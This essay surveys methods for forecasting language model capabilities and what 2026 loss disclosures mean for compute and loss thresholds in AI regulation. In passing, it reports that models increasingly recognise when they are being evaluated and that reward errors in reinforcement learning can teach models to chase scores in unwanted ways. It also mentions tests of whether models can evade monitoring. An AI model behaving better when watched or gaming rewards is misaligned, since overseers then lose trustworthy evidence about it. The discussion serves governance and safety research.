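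"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" presented its fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them four months later against 20 newer models. Few studies have made such a test, and the forecasts held up. The newer models included Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 450 times as much compute as the largest model used to fit the curves. This extrapolation is less impressive than it sounds, because the curves predict a model's performance on one task from its scores on other benchmarks, such as mathematics and programming. A developer who wanted to use them before training would first have to predict those other scores, which would add another source of error.

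Two methods from 2026 use the early part of a training run to predict the rest. One of them, Hu and colleagues' NeuNeu, is a small neural network trained on data from 144 training runs of other models. It predicts a model's later benchmark scores from its scores over the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, which fit an S-shaped curve relating score to average loss.

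Hu and colleagues helped the logistic laws by giving them the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. But only NeuNeu received the model's early scores, which account for much of its advantage over the logistic laws. A version of NeuNeu given those scores but no token probabilities still beat the logistic laws on nine of the ten benchmarks for which the paper gives separate results. Unlike most of these methods, NeuNeu also gives uncertainty ranges. Those meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

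Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure progress that doesn't yet show in benchmark scores. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow someone else's solution. The researchers therefore give the model worked solutions written by a stronger model, including ones that reach a wrong answer, and measure how well it predicts each step, for example how often the next token is among its five most likely guesses. They tested this on one 7-billion-parameter model, using the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps to forecast its final accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and it did worse than both alternatives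 on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions.

### Forecasting an ability that is still near zero

If every small model scores near zero on a task, very different curves fit their scores about equally well. One way around this is to make the task easier by a known amount, forecast scores on the easier version, and use those to estimate scores on the original.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did it by training small models on the task itself. Fine-tuning makes the jump in performance appear in weaker models, and more examples move it further. The method has three steps:

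1. Fine-tune several saved versions of a small model on different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss at which performance starts to rise, and fit a curve to these points.
3. Extend the curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues used only models with 3 billion parameters to predict the loss at which larger models would start to improve on four benchmarks, and their errors were less than 0.1. The forecasts did not reach far ahead, since they used 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about 2 times less on the other two benchmarks. An error of 0.1 can also correspond to a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for a hard programming benchmark, the researchers predicted that improvement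 would start at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model. They calculated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast. The method also does not predict the score a larger model will get once it starts to improve.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model unchanged and give it hints. They show it part of a worked solution, hide some of the solution's words, or let a stronger model influence each token it writes. Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, they fit the score as an S-shaped function of

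β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃

where C is compute, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. Help and compute are thus interchangeable at a fixed rate. If β₂ were four times β₁ (an invented ratio), raising H by half a unit would be worth a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero to predict how a larger model will do on the original test.

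A forecast based on models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP came within 3 points of the 25.9% that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored on GSM8K. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models was 13 points too low. Across nine such forecasts from different sets of smaller models, the largest error was 6.6 points, and the most distant forecast used 1/5,600 of the larger model's compute. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. These results extend accurate forecasting to problems that small models almost never solve, over the same thousandfold increase in compute that OpenAI covered with GPT-4.

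The thousandfold result comes from one benchmark and one target model, and it relied on a stronger model that was given the solution. It also required several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error across the nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

The table compares the methods. The errors are not directly comparable, because the tasks and distances differ.

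| Method | What it needs | When it can be used | Distance tested, in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to public models (Owen) | Scores and compute of existing models | Before training | 10 times | 6 points on an average of tasks, 18 on single tasks |
| Two steps through loss (Gadre and colleagues) | Small models trained the same way | Before training | 20 times | Up to 3% of the true error rate on an average of 17 tasks, up to 82% on HellaSwag |
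| Direct power law (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models that beat chance | Before training | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Small models and task examples | Before training | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Under 0.1 in the loss at which the jump begins |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Small models and worked solutions, sometimes a stronger model | Before training | Up to 5,600 times | 3 points on GSM8K at 1,000 times and at most 6.6 at any distance, median of 4.3 across model families |
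| Shared abilities (Ruan and colleagues) | The new model's scores on other benchmarks | After training | About 450 times | Lower than forecasts from compute |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | Scores and token probabilities from the first 20% of the run | During training | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Early versions of the model and worked solutions | During training | 18 times | 2.4 points |

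### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters often predict the score the best AI will have reached by a certain date, rather than the capabilities of a particular model. This requires guessing how much developers will spend and what techniques they will invent, as well as how performance changes with compute.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on several benchmarks. He reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). When the forecasts were made, the best system solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

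New techniques contributed to both surprises. DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record using about as much training compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much training text. Gopher had scored 60%, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the improvement. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text, set the MATH record. It wrote out its reasoning, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. PaLM had used roughly eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so forecasters would have needed to anticipate the increase in compute too.

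Forecasting the performance of a particular model avoids uncertainty about dates, but not about the techniques used to build it. Stephen McAleese's amateur forecast for GPT-4 ignored algorithmic advances, and its prediction for the MMLU benchmark was 7 points too low.

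## What do gains after pretraining mean for forecasts and safety thresholds?

Forecasts made from small pretrained models leave out post-training and elicitation, which is the search by developers and users for better ways to draw out what a trained model can do. A model can gain abilities either way while its pretraining loss stays the same.

The simplest method is to change the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out its intermediate steps, often by showing it worked examples. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can solve a problem in stages. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., Google, 2022) reported that eight worked examples raised PaLM's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 18% to 57%. The technique did not help models that were much smaller, so a developer who tried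 it only on those would have concluded that it did not work.

Developers can also give a model tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, or fine-tune it on examples of the work they want. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, a program grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to build o1, a "reasoning model" that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and released the first versions in September 2024.

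### How large the gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compares such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and 55% with a calculator. If a similar model without a calculator needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 55%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 8. Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5 on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are estimates from published results, and a technique with a gain of 20 on one task may not help on another.

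A forecaster can try to include these gains by predicting the best score developers will reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of the typical score. *Prescriptive Scaling* (2026) did this with about 5,000 existing evaluation results and 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the top scores at each level of compute, then checked whether later models stayed below it. On most tasks the curve held steady, so pretraining compute gave a usable ceiling. But the ceiling kept rising in mathematical reasoning, where developers were making rapid progress after pretraining.

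Another option is to publish separate forecasts for different levels of effort. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It predicted 54% for models with basic prompts and tools and 87% for models with highly optimized ones. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The 33-point gap between the forecasts is far larger than the errors of the best methods for predicting a pretrained model's scores.

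### What the loss figures of 2026 revealed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on its private code. Anthropic published its own figures 12 days later. Outsiders could then compare loss with capability in the leading companies' models, and one had often changed without the other.

The table shows four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and from Anthropic's version of the index. The loss figures and Anthropic's scores appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the Anthropic disclosure.

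| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 18 to 22 points higher. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, so they would have taken about three years to gain 18 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

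Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss could therefore have missed most of that progress.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss began falling much faster, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor that of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed a similar acceleration. In METR's analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The factor ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

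One possible reason, suggested by METR researchers, is that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason at length, and improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. The acceleration might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it divides text into tokens, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out code set is small. He doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

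Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two sources of progress. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

index score = a + b·(loss) + c·(release date)

where a, b and c are constants. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss, and it came to 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores at fixed loss rose 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code. But release date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

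### A forecast of abilities without names

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that "further transformative capabilities" should be expected at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If loss kept falling at the rate METR measured after February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

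Pachocki's forecast gives a loss and, with METR's trend, an approximate date, but it doesn't specify which capabilities the model will have. Almost any impressive result at that loss would therefore seem to confirm it. To be falsifiable, the forecast would have to specify a task and a score.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, said in response to OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted by Mowshowitz). Taken literally, this is too strong, because Snell and colleagues had predicted the loss at which models would begin to improve on a hard programming benchmark. But it is fair for the abilities that people now associate with the chart, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, lists as fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity,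 then results on open mathematical problems. People matched these abilities to points on the curve after the models existed, and each ability also depended on what OpenAI did after pretraining.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, built a case for regulation on this kind of uncertainty. They called it the unexpected capabilities problem, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

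1. Overall performance improves smoothly with scale, but specific abilities can improve suddenly.
2. A general-purpose model can attempt so many tasks that nobody can test them all.
3. After release, people can add abilities through fine-tuning, better prompts and tools.
4. Some of the abilities a model might gain could seriously endanger the public.
5. A dangerous ability can therefore arise without the developer predicting or noticing it, before or after release.

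They concluded that developers should have to assess a model's risks before releasing it and keep monitoring it afterwards.

The first premise is the most disputed, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the debate over emergence. But the conclusion holds without it, because even an ability that improves gradually will surprise a developer who never measures it, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out about untested abilities. The third premise has become stronger since 2023, because the jump in capability from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss. This premise applies most fully to models whose parameters are public, since anyone can fine-tune them and the developer cannot take them back.

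One reply is that developers don't need to forecast an ability if they can detect it in time. They can test the model repeatedly during training, and again after fine-tuning and release. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch advances in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as well as computing power. Frequent tests also make forecasting easier, because each forecast only has to reach the next test. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores to within a few points over increases larger than fourfold.

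Testing can catch many abilities that forecasts miss, but failing to find an ability does not show that the model lacks it. A low score may mean only that the testers used poor prompts or tools, and a technique with a compute-equivalent gain above 5 improves a model more than quadrupling its compute would. Testers can also miss a dangerous ability because they didn't think to test for it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. 机器之心 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of four recent Claude models for awareness of being evaluated, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

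### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same figure as an example of a simple test for potentially dangerous models.

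*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using compute thresholds as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability and therefore with risk. A developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it to some extent, and it is hard to reduce without weakening the model. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold avoids burdening small companies. Heim and Koessler think the threshold should select models for closer examination, and that developers should choose precautions based on the results of that examination, not on compute.

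Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model's abilities with little extra compute. She also argues that nobody knows which dangerous abilities appear at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, so lawmakers had little scientific basis for choosing either threshold.

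Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 supports Hooker on the higher threshold. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure includes post-training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another commenter there noted that the largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan wrote only "most". Kaplan also thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

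A compute threshold used as a first filter can include some harmless models, because examination will clear them, but it should not miss the most capable ones. A threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of them. Part of California's law still applies, because a large company that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework. The law also requires a report with each new frontier model, but not with models below the threshold.

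Lowering the compute threshold would help for a while. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, the same as the EU's, but the algorithmic progress that brought leading models below 10^26 would eventually bring them below 10^25 too. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

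### Limits on loss

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not go beyond each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models' behaviour. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, so it is a closer measure of capability. It sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum as benchmark scores do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also sees it as an early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. He did not specify the first limit or a start date.

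Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 机器之心 sets out in detail. The first is that loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading companies, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and developers would probably respond by putting more effort into post-training.

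Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by training partly on a different objective. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to text containing that letter. Customers care about performance rather than loss, so to lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about what the product can do. An auditor could catch that lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

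The third objection is that models could become less safe if developers could not improve pretraining, because developers might apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to seek high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same post-training, and the score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

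This is the weakest of the three objections because its evidence comes from four models, and the largest was also the most aware of being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and concedes that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less of it to read.

The first two objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to let outside evaluators test models before release, with access similar to that of company staff. The remaining disagreement is over how much to rely on loss. Comparing loss between the two companies is also difficult because they measure it on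 different private data.

### Thresholds that depend on expectations

Companies' safety policies mostly use capability thresholds, which require stronger precautions once a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon. These thresholds don't need a proxy for capability, but a developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold may act too late. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one.

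Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

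Here a forecast triggers a safety duty before any test could. Outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a compute total or a test score, and the same evidence from current models would not have triggered the duty if Anthropic had expected slower progress. Anthropic was forecasting a broad rate of progress, whereas a threshold that depended on one expected ability, such as designing a pathogen, would require a prediction about a single task, where forecasting errors have been largest.
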